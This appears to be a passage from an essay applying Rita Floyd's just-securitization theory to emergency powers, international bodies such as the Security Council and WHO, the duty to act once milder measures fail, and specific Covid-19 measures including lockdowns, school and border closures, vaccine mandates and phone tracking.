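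Their governments would have good reason to vote against the restrictions. The measure could still be right, because the other 7 billion people matter too, but this is why the people it harms should have a say, and perhaps a claim to compensation. In this example, shipping test kits to the affected hospitals might remove most of the harm, and a committee from the poorer countries would probably think of that sooner than the great powers would.

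### When the actor stands to gain

Floyd's protection against self-interested emergencies depends heavily on right intention, because an actor can name a good referent object and still want something else. Hungary's emergency law of March 2020 is an example. It let the government rule by decree with no end date, and it made spreading false information that hampered the Covid-19 response a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The epidemic was real and some emergency powers were plainly useful against it, but the open-ended powers and the threat to journalists clearly benefited the government. Parliament ended the arrangement in June. Critics might see the law as evidence of the government's true motives, while supporters would say that nobody knew how long the epidemic would last.

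A government that cares only about staying in office may save just as many lives as a sincere one. Read strictly, Floyd's theory makes the first government's emergency measures impermissible, which seems a bad result for the people they would save. It would be more sensible to let the measures continue under someone else's control, if anyone else can run them.

The question also arises when companies warn that a technology they sell could destroy humanity. The warning may be true and sincere. It may also advertise the product's power, or lead to licensing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

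In most cases, the company only raises the alarm and a government imposes the emergency measures. The government is then the securitizing actor in Floyd's full sense, so its intention is the one that has to be right. The company's interest in the outcome is mainly a reason to check its evidence independently. An oil company's warning about a leaking pipeline could be accurate even if the company hoped to sell the replacement, and an inspector could check the pipe.

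A company would itself need right intention if it took extraordinary measures, such as secretly reading its customers' messages or disabling a rival's computers. Floyd's *The Duty to Secure* (2024) considers whether non-state actors could even have a moral duty to securitize, and Law & Liberty's review, *Security's Mission Creep*, singles out her discussion of commercial firms as especially interesting. A firm that makes the dangerous product has a special difficulty, because it could reduce the danger by no longer making it. It may reply that its competitors would carry on. A fair test of that reply is whether the firm would accept a halt that outside inspectors enforced on everyone, including itself.

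Outsiders can check the sincerity of a company or a government by comparing its words with its actions, as Floyd would have states do with a possible aggressor. Several kinds of evidence seem useful:

- **Costs to the actor.** A minister who shuts factories owned by her party's biggest donors is more believable than one whose measures cost her nothing.
- **Earlier and private statements.** If internal documents treat the danger as seriously as the speeches do, and did so before there was anything to gain, the actor probably believes in it.
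- **Treatment of gains.** An actor can agree in advance to give up extra profits, or to let a court or an opposition-led committee examine its use of new powers.
- **Consistency.** A government that declares an emergency over a rival's dangerous research but ignores the same research at home is probably not trying to protect humanity.

These checks are not conclusive. A cynical government may accept an end date because it expects to renew the powers, and a sincere one may refuse to publish evidence that would help terrorists. The checks work better on a democracy with courts and a free press, which produces far more evidence about its motives than a dictatorship or a secret group.

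### The Security Council and the World Health Organization

International bodies look like better candidates to act for humanity than a single state or company, since nearly every country belongs to them. In *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen describes how they take emergency powers through "authority leaps", abruptly exceeding their normal powers in a crisis and justifying this by necessity.

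Resolution 1373 is one of his examples. The Security Council had previously acted like a police force, intervening in particular conflicts, but with this resolution it made general laws for the whole world. Many of the new obligations came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which only a minority of UN members had ratified by September 2001. Joining the treaty had been optional, but the resolution bound every state. There was no public debate, and a Colombian diplomat on the Council later asked who would have dared to object at such a moment.

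The United States wrote most of the resolution, with some help from Britain, and based it largely on its own domestic law, so complying was no burden. The resolution did the most harm in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new rules to suppress their opponents. In Floyd's terms, those governments broke the rule that executors must aim measures only at the threat. The resolution also makes Hobson and Corry's prediction look plausible, because the Council spoke for the international community while its most powerful member set the terms.

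De Londras describes the world's acceptance of the resolution as partly voluntary and partly coerced. Almost every state reported on its progress within months, which was an almost unprecedented level of cooperation. But the resolution was legally binding and a new committee monitored compliance, so the reports are weak evidence of consent.

The World Health Organization (WHO) acted much more independently in 2003, during the outbreak of SARS, a new respiratory disease that infected 8,096 people and killed 774. Under the rules of the time, the WHO could not publish information about an outbreak without the affected state's approval. Its secretariat nevertheless advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, without involving either in the decision. It later extended the warnings to ten areas in all, including parts of Canada, and publicly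 criticized China, which had been withholding information. Kreuder-Sonnen found no sign that any government had helped plan these actions.

Advice not to travel does much less harm than a police cordon, so it may not count as an extraordinary measure under Floyd's definition. The advice was exceptional because the WHO had no mandate to give it over a government's objections. Roe had this kind of case in mind, where how officials decide matters more than which measure they choose. Judged by its aims, the WHO did well, because it was trying to protect people from a deadly disease. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks its intervention may have saved lives, but he also points out that the warnings did no harm to the other powerful states, and he doubts that an international organization can take emergency powers without at least their silent consent.

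Requiring the Security Council's approval is a serious weakness when the great powers are themselves the source of the danger, because each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of letting the Council act against a real threat, all five would do so only about 17 per cent of the time. A simple majority of twenty equally reliable states would support action about 95 per cent of the time. In practice the veto is even more obstructive, because a permanent member is least likely to agree when the threat comes from its own weapons or companies.

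A summary of his book, E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, gives three reasons for caution about giving these bodies more freedom to act. Officials who expand their own powers bypass the people who are supposed to grant them. International organizations generally lack emergency constitutions, so their exceptional measures tend to be informal and secretive. Powerful states can also use an organization to impose their own preferences. Outside courts have sometimes checked these powers. In 2008, the European Union's highest court struck down EU rules implementing Security Council sanctions against suspected terrorists, who had been blacklisted without any way to appeal, and the Security Council gradually accepted some limits.

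Power can also corrupt an organization's judgement about what counts as an emergency. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, call this the "emergency trap". Once an organization has emergency powers, it faces fewer obstacles to declaring the next emergency and has more reason to do so. Right intention can therefore fail gradually, even if everyone involved began with good motives.

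One way to reduce the temptation is to separate the job of establishing that a threat exists from the power to respond to it. The WHO's present rules, adopted in 2005, partly do this. According to *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder, 2014), the organization can declare an international health emergency but can only recommend measures, although governments treat its declarations as authoritative in practice. National governments, which their own courts and voters can sometimes restrain, decide whether to close a border or impose a quarantine.

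A similar body for other threats to humanity could publish its evidence and include members from the countries most likely to be harmed. It would be well placed to expose a false alarm from a government or company with something to gain, but it could not make a great power stop doing something dangerous. Giving it that authority through the UN would probably require an amendment to the UN Charter, which any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block.

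## Must ordinary politics fail first?

Floyd's five starting conditions permit emergency measures but do not require them. In *The Duty to Secure* (2024), she argues that a government has a duty to take such measures once milder ones have failed.

Floyd builds this answer on last resort, the rule that a state may go to war only when nothing else will do. Just war theorists use the rule to restrain states, but in her 2019 article on the obligation to securitize, Floyd uses it to identify when restraint becomes wrong. On the strictest reading, an actor must exhaust every alternative. Emergency measures would then never be a duty, because someone can always propose another round of talks. On the weakest reading, the actor only has to compare the options in advance and pick the best. This is quick, but Floyd thinks it is no longer about last resort. She prefers a middle reading, in which the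 actor must try the alternatives at least once. She accepts that this can cause harm by delaying the best response.

In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd calls the point at which the duty to securitize begins "must cause". It consists of just cause, right intention, macro-proportionality and last resort. Last resort replaces chance of success, because the actor no longer has to predict how well the alternatives would work. The other conditions remain, since nobody can have a duty to do something impermissible.

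In the poisoned reservoir case, the city expected 400 deaths if it relied on warnings and bottled water, and about 50 if it closed the mains and searched buildings. On a simple reading of Floyd's theory, the city would be permitted to close the mains at once but would have no duty to do so until the warnings had visibly failed. Such a delay would be hard to justify to the roughly 350 people whom acting at once was expected to save.

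### Why permission is not yet a duty

Floyd holds that a government does not always have to adopt emergency measures, even when they are the best way to protect people. She admits that this position is not easy to justify, although most of the security scholars she consulted shared it. She relies on supererogation, the idea that some acts are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. One of her examples is a nurse who works twelve hours instead of the contracted eight so that a colleague can attend a funeral. Floyd thinks there is moral value in choosing to do such things, and that actors facing a threat should also have some choice about how to respond.

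A government must protect people by ordinary means. Floyd calls this the obligation to politicize, and the duty to securitize depends on it. Her earlier theory treated deliberate inaction as a possible alternative to emergency measures. By 2024 she had almost entirely ruled it out, because a real existential threat to something valuable requires responsible actors to act. Some writers suggest that states should not respond to terrorism, because it works by spreading fear. Floyd replies that this is easy to recommend in the abstract, but that states owe their citizens security.

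The value of choice seems a weak reason for letting a government hold back, because in Floyd's theory autonomy is a basic need of human beings, and governments have no needs. Her argument about certainty is better. A forecast that emergency measures will work best may be enough to permit them, but she thinks an actor can be sure only after trying the other options. Emergency measures are almost certain to harm someone, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before requiring them.

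Trying milder measures also saves resources. Floyd imagines an actor that faces ten threats. Emergency measures are judged best against all ten, but the actor has the means to securitize only five. If it tries ordinary measures against each, some threats will shrink, and it will learn which ones still need an emergency response. A duty to securitize that arose too easily would also repeatedly conflict with the state's duty to uphold civil liberties. Floyd finds a precedent in debates about humanitarian intervention, where many writers who think states must sometimes use force to stop atrocities want them to try diplomacy or sanctions first.

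### Oberman's objection and the cost of acting

Writing in 2015 about wars to rescue people in other countries, the philosopher Kieran Oberman argued that no just war is optional. In his view, leaders should not force soldiers and taxpayers to bear greater burdens than people have a duty to bear for strangers in dire need. A war that would exceed this limit is impermissible, and an otherwise just war that would stay within it is required.

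Floyd replies that a government can rightly do more than its duty. She borrows a test from the philosopher Justin Weinberg, who asks whether it would be unjust *not* to perform the act. She thinks most reasonable people would say that a state commits no injustice if it declines to suffer heavy losses to save foreigners, and that many would also admire a state that accepted those losses. She adds that voters empower their representatives to make some decisions without consulting them. Weinberg also considers whether a public could authorize such sacrifices through a fair procedure, but Floyd can't use this argument, because her theory requires neither legitimate authority nor consent.

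Floyd's reply explains why emergency measures can be optional when they are very burdensome, but it doesn't cover measures that impose little burden. Suppose a government could stop an epidemic from reaching a neighbouring country by closing one port for ten days, with little burden on anyone. Oberman would say that it must close the port. Floyd could disagree only by arguing that the government should first find out whether something milder works. That would justify a short delay, but it wouldn't make closing the port optional.

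Even after milder measures have failed, a duty can also lapse if fulfilling it would require too great a sacrifice. Floyd quotes McMahan's example of a stranger who drops a $1,000 bill on a high bridge. A passer-by should save the bill if he only has to step on it, but he has no obligation to go over the edge to catch it. Similarly, a state must protect people in other countries unless doing so would cause prohibitive harm to its own flourishing. Floyd treats a just state's duty to its own people as much harder to escape. In her review of Floyd's book for *Perspectives on Politics*, Cornelia Baciu quotes the claim that just states have an "overriding duty of self-securitization" once must cause is satisfied.

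A threat to all of humanity also endangers a powerful state's own citizens, so the state could not treat its response as charity towards foreigners. Cost might still excuse a poor country from acting if its economy depended on the industry that had to close and richer countries could carry the burden instead.

The duty holds even when success is unlikely, as long as the emergency measures remain proportionate and no milder option would do better. It does not relax the rules of conduct, and Floyd rejects the idea that a true last resort allows harsher methods. In this chapter she describes torture as wrong but sometimes excusable under extreme pressure, and more readily excusable when no other option was left.

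### How long must an actor wait?

An actor has to give milder measures enough time to fail, but not so much that it needlessly endangers the people it should protect. Floyd calls this period the "sufficient-time gap". The actor does not have to invent new policies or try existing ones one at a time, since governments normally use several at once. It should do what it ordinarily does about such a problem, and may also copy well-known measures from elsewhere. Floyd excludes measures that could not possibly work, such as a state-organized prayer for rain.

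She tests the idea on six invented cases and assumes in each that emergency measures are already permissible.

| Case | Origin of the threat | Danger to life | Ordinary measures | Sign that they have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election: a foreign state manipulates a vote | Intended | Not lethal | Routine cyber defence, diplomacy, public education | The democratic process is still not secure, judged partly by polls on false beliefs |
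| Jihad terror: cells plan attacks | Intended | Direct | Ordinary policing and criminal law | The number of attacks, including foiled ones, does not fall |
| Immigration collapse: arrivals overwhelm poorer states | Caused | Not lethal | Jobs and development abroad, normal border checks | The number of arrivals does not fall markedly |
| Climate disaster: warming leads to wars and an epidemic | Caused | Indirect | International agreements to cut emissions | Emissions do not fall enough to stabilize temperatures |
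| Dengue threat: an unprecedented outbreak | Natural | Direct | Public education, repellent, mosquito nets | New infections do not fall |
| Drought disaster: a city of 500,000 runs short of water | Natural | Indirect | Saving water, fixing leaks, new sources | Reserves drop too fast |

Signs such as infections and water levels are fairly easy to measure. The number of foiled terrorist plots is harder to interpret, because police who get better at finding plots will report more of them even if the country is becoming safer. Some cases also have a deadline. In the election case, the vote is two months away, so a six-month trial of diplomacy would be pointless.

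Floyd rejects the general rule that actors should wait less time before using emergency measures against lethal threats. If larger death tolls always came first, the worldwide climate disaster would require emergency measures sooner than the drought. She thinks it would be wrong to make half a million people wait longer for that reason. Saving 500 people from severe harm may also do more good than preventing 15 deaths. She argues that once emergency measures are permissible, the actor has already established that the threat is bad enough to justify them. She makes an exception when an actor can deal with only one of two threats that affect equal numbers of people. In that case, the actor should usually choose the more lethal one.

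How long officials need to wait before turning to emergency measures depends in practice on how long it takes to see whether a measure is working. For dengue, Floyd expects this to take days or weeks. For emissions it could take 18 months or more, because a recession or a seasonal drop in heating can look like a successful policy. The origin of a threat doesn't settle how long to wait. Natural threats may seem to need a shorter wait because officials can't negotiate with a mosquito, as they sometimes can with people who cause a threat, but they can't negotiate with an unknown terrorist who acts alone either.

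Floyd is right that a threat's lethality gives no formula for how long to wait, but she seems to dismiss it too quickly. Even when emergency measures are permissible because they are worth their harm, it may be better to start them next month than today. Suppose the measures would kill 200 people, and another month of milder measures has a 30 per cent chance of making them unnecessary. Waiting then saves an expected 60 lives. It is worthwhile if the threat kills 20 more people because of the delay, but not if it kills 500 more. So how quickly a threat kills affects how long an actor should wait.

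### Who decides that politics has failed?

A government and most of civil society may disagree about whether milder measures have failed. Floyd would have the government defer to a "reasonable person", a legal standard rather than a real individual. In practice, the government would publicly add up the reasons and evidence on each side. Floyd also suggests that states keep records of past threats, what they tried and for how long, so that later governments could use these cases as courts use precedents. She points out that even if the government wrongly decides that the time for milder measures is over, emergency measures were already permissible.

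That reassurance covers only one type of mistake. A government that waits too long may let people die, and it can always say that its policy needs another year. A minister who wants emergency powers could also underfund the milder policy and then announce that it had failed. In either case the government is judging its own conduct. It would be safer if the government stated, when the milder policy begins, what would count as failure and by what date, and let a court or an independent auditor check the result. The asteroid warning groups do something similar when they agree on their thresholds before anyone has found a dangerous object.

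### When nobody can learn from the failure

Taken literally, last resort requires ordinary politics to fail before emergency measures are used. If that failure would kill everyone, the requirement would be met only when it was too late to act, and nobody would be left to conclude that ordinary politics had failed. By contrast, a city that fails to control dengue one month can use what it learned the next.

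Years without a disaster do not show that a policy works, either. Suppose a treaty aims to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Even if the treaty had no effect, the chance of ten years without the catastrophe would be 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90 per cent.

This problem affects the duty to act but not the permission to act. An actor with a just cause may still choose emergency measures without trying anything else first, if it judges that they have the best chance of success and the other starting conditions hold. But the theory no longer gives grounds for condemning a government that could have acted and chose to wait, which is a serious loss when the threat is to everyone.

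Floyd allows exceptions. She says a state under attack from ballistic missiles must try to shoot them down, because it is too late for diplomacy. The state has sufficient evidence that the alternatives won't work, even though it hasn't tried them. In a footnote, she accepts that modelling can sometimes provide such evidence, as it might for research vaccines. So trying an option matters to her because it produces evidence, and an actor that already has that evidence doesn't need to try it.

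The missile attack is much easier to judge than most threats to humanity. Radar can detect the missiles, and their flight time is short and predictable. Trying to shoot them down would harm few people, even if the alarm were false. A government that wanted to close a whole field of research by force would have weaker evidence and would do far more harm if it was wrong.

Modelling can help if someone has measured the inputs. Suppose ten secret laboratories could each make a weapon capable of killing everyone, and inspectors find 60 per cent of the dummy laboratories planted to test them. If each search is independent, the chance of finding all ten real ones is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. The government would know that inspections alone were inadequate before anyone had released a weapon. If nobody had run the test, both the 60 per cent and the result calculated from it would be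 guesses.

Floyd's principle also contains a qualification that she does not develop. Actors may choose how to respond only if every option has some prospect of working and there is no "huge disparity" between the options. At the reservoir, the difference between 400 deaths and 50 is arguably huge. If so, the city would not be free to rely on warnings and might have to close the mains immediately. Emergency measures might likewise be required immediately against an established threat to humanity if they had an 80 per cent chance of stopping it and ordinary policy had a 5 per cent chance. This reading makes the theory more plausible, but it brings back the need for reliable forecasts, a need Floyd wanted to reduce by requiring a trial.

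### Signs of failure before a catastrophe

Floyd does not list signs of failure for a threat that could end humanity. The ones proposed here are an extension of her theory.

The clearest sign that a safeguard won't work would be its failure in a harmless test, as in the example of the dummy laboratories. If inspectors can't find a laboratory that their own government built, they are unlikely to find one whose owners are trying hard to hide it. Passing would be weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because real opponents may be cleverer than the testers.

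Small accidents can also reveal a failure, but only if outsiders can investigate them. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was evidence that the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons was not working. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the truth came out only in the 1990s.

Another sign is refusal to comply. If the people or states bound by a rule miss its deadlines, hide records or turn inspectors away, the rule is failing even if no harm has occurred yet. A danger can also grow faster than the response to it. If a law will take three years to come into force and the number of people able to build a weapon doubles every six months, that number will be 64 times larger by the time the law applies.

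A single occurrence of any of these signs should not be enough to conclude that ordinary politics has failed. Governments can retrain inspectors and rewrite bad rules, and these are ordinary measures too. It seems reasonable to say that politics has failed when the repaired measures also fail, or when there is no time left to repair them.

The other parts of must cause would still apply. Even if Western governments had known the truth about Sverdlovsk in 1979, they would have had no duty to attack Soviet laboratories, since an attack could have started a nuclear war. Some dangers may give no warning at all. For these, an actor would have a duty only if it could show by other means that ordinary policy was hopeless.

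### Can officials use the theory?

In the 2022 symposium on Floyd's 2019 book, Loader doubted that officials could use her theory in an emergency. Floyd admits that some of its tests are hard to answer and may take a lot of work. She replied that there is often more time than people assume, and she also pointed to the rules of war. Governments that fail to get the Security Council's approval for a war usually try hard to justify it on other grounds, because the public knows that wars need a justification. Floyd hopes that emergency measures will come to need one too.

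The 2024 book answers Loader in part. While officials try milder measures, they gain time and evidence, and they could consult records of earlier cases. But they must also decide when the milder measures have failed, which is another difficult judgement. The book helps least with the fastest threats, for which officials would have to rely on the missile exception.

Reviewers have raised similar doubts about putting the theory into practice. Baciu finds the argument compelling but asks from whose perspective an emergency is just. Floyd answers that threats can be objective, but Baciu thinks this sounds more like a Kantian imperative than something governments could implement "in times of contested politics". Baciu expects members of the Security Council to keep disagreeing about what is just.

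In *The duty to secure and the Just war* (*Journal of International Political Theory*), Brown (2025) calls Floyd's work original and creative but argues that her reliance on analytical just war theory limits how far her ideas can be applied. Analytical theorists work out precise principles, often using simplified cases such as the runaway trolley. The criticism has some force against Floyd's six cases, because they assume that the threat is real and that emergency measures are permissible, which are usually the points that governments and their critics dispute.

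### The politics that comes before an emergency

Loader also criticized the 2019 theory for almost entirely overlooking ordinary politics. He called the theory "a politics of radical limitation, not a politics of transformation". In his view, how often emergencies occur depends partly on social exclusion and conflicts over status, and on how well democratic institutions handle the resulting tensions. A theory that only limits emergency powers does not address the anxiety that makes people want them.

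Floyd's later book gives ordinary politics a much larger role. Governments have a duty to try it, and when nobody else protects the people under threat, the Security Council has the primary duty to see that ordinary measures are taken. Some of the measures in her six cases, such as funding an impartial public broadcaster or creating jobs in the countries that migrants leave, are close to what Loader wanted. In the conclusion, Floyd calls mandatory securitization a necessary evil and argues that leaders should ultimately remove the sources of insecurity instead of reacting to crises.

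A reviewer in Law & Liberty objects to separating emergencies from ordinary politics. Floyd describes both war and securitization as exceptional politics. The reviewer prefers Clausewitz's view of war as a continuation of politics, because ordinary politics brings restraints with it. The reviewer also warns that a state of exception can obscure people's traditional rights and duties. Floyd's rules of conduct are meant to prevent this, but they protect only a short list of rights.

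Her theory also sets no standard for how good ordinary politics has to be. She says politicization is, at its most basic, what actors usually do about a type of problem. A country with weak regulators and underfunded hospitals would therefore have less to try before its duty to use emergency measures began, even though a better-run country might deal with the same danger without them.

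## Which pandemic measures could be justified?

Floyd's dengue case is set in Gabenia, an imaginary developing country in the subtropics. Favourable weather has produced far more infected mosquitoes than usual, many patients are developing severe dengue, and children are dying in unprecedented numbers. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* describes a possible emergency response. The government could make vaccination compulsory, send police or soldiers to enforce curfews at the hours when mosquitoes bite most, and confine infected people to special areas, because mosquitoes that bite them can spread the virus to others. It could also use vaccines that haven't been through the standard trials.

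The alternative relies on persuasion. Gabenia would teach people to seal water containers and empty standing water, where mosquitoes breed. It would also give out free repellent and nets, and ask people to wear long sleeves and stay indoors at dawn and dusk.

Floyd doesn't claim that every emergency measure in her cases would pass her rules of conduct, and the biology of dengue counts against several of them. Roughly three in four infections cause no symptoms, and mosquitoes can pick up the virus from people who feel well. Detaining every patient would therefore leave most carriers free, and executors may not use a harmful measure that doesn't work. A curfew is doubtful too, because the main dengue mosquito lives and bites indoors. Singapore had more than 35,000 cases in 2020, a record at the time, while much of the population was working from home. Elsewhere dengue fell that year as people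 moved around less, so Gabenia would need local evidence on whether a curfew would work.

A dengue vaccination campaign in the Philippines shows the risk of rushing vaccines. In 2016 the government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, which had passed large trials. Late in 2017 its maker, Sanofi, warned that the vaccine could make a later dengue infection more severe in people who had not had dengue before vaccination. By then more than 800,000 children had received it. A vaccine that skipped such trials could have worse undetected problems. Offering it to informed volunteers would do less harm than forcing it on everyone.

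One of the best-tested measures against dengue involves no coercion. In a randomized trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, researchers released mosquitoes in 12 of 24 areas. The mosquitoes carried *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to transmit the virus. Dengue was 77 per cent lower in those areas than in the other 12. But the insects take months to establish themselves, so Gabenia would have had to start before the outbreak.

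### Floyd's verdict on Britain

In her interview with E-IR, Floyd applied her starting conditions to Britain in March and April 2020, though she said she hadn't done much work on the case. The British people were a just referent object, and excess mortality in England was above 100 per cent, so deaths had more than doubled. The government also asked people to protect the National Health Service, but Floyd doubts that the virus endangered the service itself. If hospitals overflowed, the patients who went without care would be the ones threatened. She has no doubt that the government meant to protect people, because she sees little it could gain from a lockdown.

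Floyd argues that the lockdown met macro-proportionality at first, when much of the harm was that people could not socialize. Each further day did more damage to the economy and to people with other illnesses, and she mentions 44,000 delayed cancer cases by March 2021. A government therefore has to keep reassessing whether a lockdown is proportionate. Floyd also thinks a national lockdown plausibly had better prospects than voluntary shielding, in which vulnerable people choose to stay at home. She concludes that lockdown was permissible but not obligatory, because the government could have tried milder policies first.

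However, the death figures came too late to justify the decision to lock down. Deaths in England had barely risen above normal when Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March. Ministers were relying mainly on forecasts. One from Imperial College London, a week earlier, predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody responded, and about 250,000 if households with symptoms isolated themselves and older people kept their distance. Under an evidence-relative standard, a careful forecast can be enough to justify an emergency measure.

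The government may also have had more to gain than Floyd allows. According to *COVID-19 and the Limits of Critical Security Theory* (Holland and Jarvis, 2024), more than half of the population wanted stricter emergency measures than the government had introduced. That doesn't make ministers insincere, since a popular measure can also be the right one.

Floyd judged the lockdown as a whole. The verdicts on separate measures below are independent applications of her conditions.

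### Did people have to be ordered to stay at home?

The chance-of-success condition compares a lockdown with the best milder policy, and Sweden came close to trying such a policy. In the first wave, its authorities asked people to keep their distance and avoid large gatherings, which Floyd gives as an example of politicization. The policy wasn't entirely voluntary, since the government banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes. In *The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance*, Larsson (2021) explains that securitization theory would treat Sweden as a failure, because officials recognized a deadly threat but broke no rules. He argues that they didn't want to violate the constitution or established procedures.

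By the end of June 2020, official counts put Covid-19 deaths at about 5 per 100,000 people in Norway, 10 in Denmark, over 50 in Sweden and 60 in Britain. Norway and Denmark had closed down early and Britain late. But from 2020 to 2022, Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. These comparisons support early action more clearly than they support compulsion.

The Royal Society's *COVID-19* (2023) reviewed the evidence on masks, distancing, contact tracing, border controls and other measures that don't use drugs or vaccines. Controlled trials were rare because governments were in a hurry and introduced many measures at once, and researchers had no ready-made protocols for testing them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from observational studies, where other differences between places can distort the results. Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea kept infections very low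 for about 18 months with strict packages of measures, and the Royal Society concluded that such packages had "unequivocally" reduced infections. The review didn't assess economic or social harms, so it covers only the benefits side of macro-proportionality.

Estimates of lives saved differ enormously, partly because researchers compare lockdown with different things. In 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that interventions in 11 European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May, compared with a model in which nobody changed their behaviour. Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled studies that compared strict policies with milder ones, and estimated that the lockdowns of spring 2020 reduced Covid-19 deaths by about 3 per cent. Critics dispute their choice of studies, but the chance-of-success condition requires a comparison with milder policies, as they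 made.

Mobile-phone data suggest why the difference is so large. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared visits to American businesses on either side of local boundaries where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points overall, but the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. Most people had already decided to stay away. If so, the orders caused only a small part of the economic damage and prevented only a small part of the infections.

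The UK Covid-19 Inquiry put more weight on timing in its November 2025 report on political decision-making. It accepted that the government had no real alternative to a lockdown by 23 March 2020, but blamed earlier delay for this. It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. It also thought that introducing milder restrictions sooner might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. The statistician Simon Wood has challenged part of this account, inferring from the dates of deaths that fatal infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began.

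This dispute exposes a difficulty with Floyd's idea of a trial period. She expects officials in Gabenia to learn within days or weeks whether voluntary measures are working. Britain gave voluntary distancing one week, but hospital admissions follow infection by about ten days, and infections had been doubling every three or four days. If they kept doubling every three and a half days, they would multiply about sevenfold before admissions showed that the advice had failed. Testing random samples of the population shortens the delay, but Britain's national infection survey only started in late April.

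A short lockdown could therefore be justified when a lethal virus is spreading fast, hospitals are close to overflowing, and officials can't yet tell whether advice is working. Greece acted early, cancelling festivals the day after its first case in February and closing schools and shops by 16 March (Papadimos 2020, *COVID-19 in Greece*). It counted fewer than 200 deaths by the end of June. But *Killing me Softly?*, a legal study of the Greek response, notes that restrictions persisted for asylum seekers after the government began lifting them for others in May. Those later restrictions broke the rules of conduct unless the risk in the camps was higher and no gentler measure would have reduced it.

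### Schools

In most cases, whether closing schools is justified depends on macro-proportionality. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about a third of a school year's learning, and that poorer children had lost more. Sweden kept schools open for pupils under 16, and reading tests of about 97,000 primary pupils there showed no loss.

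The risk to Swedish children was very small. Of the 1.95 million aged 1 to 16, none died of Covid-19 between March and June 2020, and 15 needed intensive care. The risk to adults was greater. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues (2021) compared teachers in lower-secondary schools, which stayed open, with teachers in upper-secondary schools, which had moved online. Those who kept teaching in person were about twice as likely to test positive. Parents whose children were at open schools were about 17 per cent more likely to test positive.

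In March 2020 nobody knew how the virus affected children, and influenza spreads easily in classrooms, so closing schools for a few weeks could be justified. Later closures needed a much better reason. In November 2020 New York City closed its schools while restaurants kept serving customers indoors, which looks like a clear breach of the least-harmful rule. Uganda kept schools fully or partly closed for about 22 months, and it is hard to see how a disease that rarely harmed children could have justified that.

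### Borders

Whether a border closure can work depends mainly on whether the disease is already spreading inside the country. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) modelled the travel ban around Wuhan and estimated that it delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already left. New Zealand closed its border on 19 March 2020, when it had fewer than 30 confirmed cases, and had stopped local transmission by June.

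Much of the harm fell on citizens abroad. New Zealand had too few places in its quarantine hotels for everyone who wanted to return, and in late 2021 it allocated the places through an online draw. The High Court later accepted that compulsory quarantine was justified, but found that the draw had unlawfully kept some citizens out because it took too little account of individual need. In Floyd's terms, the policy had a just cause and a good chance of success, but its executors did not choose the least harmful way of carrying it out.

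Leaders don't always defend such closures as security measures. Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, found that the governments of Britain, Australia and New Zealand justified similar lockdowns and border closures in very different ways. If a government never declared a threat, Floyd's theory wouldn't count its closure as securitization, but the government would still owe a citizen stranded abroad the same justification.

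### Compulsory vaccination

Floyd lists compulsory vaccination among the emergency measures, but many countries have long used ordinary legislation to require childhood vaccines for school. A new vaccine requirement for every adult, under threat of repeated fines, is much closer to an extraordinary measure.

Whether a vaccine mandate could be justified depends on how well the vaccine stops people infecting others. If it protects only the person who receives it, the government can offer it and leave adults to decide, unless so many refuse that hospitals can't cope. The main Covid-19 vaccine trials measured illness, not transmission. Later studies found that vaccination reduced transmission, but that the effect faded within months and was weaker against the Omicron variant. Austria's general mandate became law in February 2022, with fines of up to €3,600. The government suspended it in March,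 before imposing any fines, because it judged the mandate disproportionate for Omicron.

Vaccine mandates for particular jobs have a stronger case, since a care worker can infect many frail people. But Sourafel Girma and David Paton estimated that England's mandate for care-home staff cut the workforce by 3 to 4 per cent, or at least 14,000 people. The mandate harmed residents overall if they lost more from having fewer staff than they gained from having vaccinated ones.

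### Tracking phones

In March 2020 Israel let its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, use a secret counterterrorism database of phone locations to find people who had been near an infected person. The state auditor later reported that about 3.5 per cent of the contacts the Shin Bet identified were infected, compared with 24 per cent of those found by human investigators. For each case it caught, the Shin Bet therefore sent far more healthy people into isolation than the investigators did. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the tracking to people who refused to cooperate with investigators.

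England and Wales used a voluntary app that recorded nearby phones by Bluetooth and didn't tell the government where anyone had been. Chris Wymant and colleagues (2021) estimated that it prevented about 284,000 cases between September and December 2020, based on modelling of the notifications it sent, or about 594,000, based on a comparison of similar areas where more and fewer people had installed it. With an option like this available, secret location tracking fails the least-harmful rule. It could pass only if a disease spread too fast for human investigators and too few people would install an app.

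Singapore's contact-tracing programme broke a different rule, Floyd's requirement that executors aim measures only at the threat. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could use the data in criminal investigations, although a minister had said that it would be used only to trace contacts. Parliament then restricted police use to serious crimes such as murder, but Floyd's rule forbids that too.

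### Soldiers and police

Using an army to build hospitals or deliver food raises no problem for Floyd's theory, but using it against the public does. In August 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, Liberian forces sealed off West Point, a crowded district of the capital. They fired on residents who tried to break out, and a teenage boy died. The government lifted the cordon after ten days. Ebola was killing around half of the people who caught it, but that didn't make each resident a lethal threat, and shooting people who are probably healthy violates their right to life.

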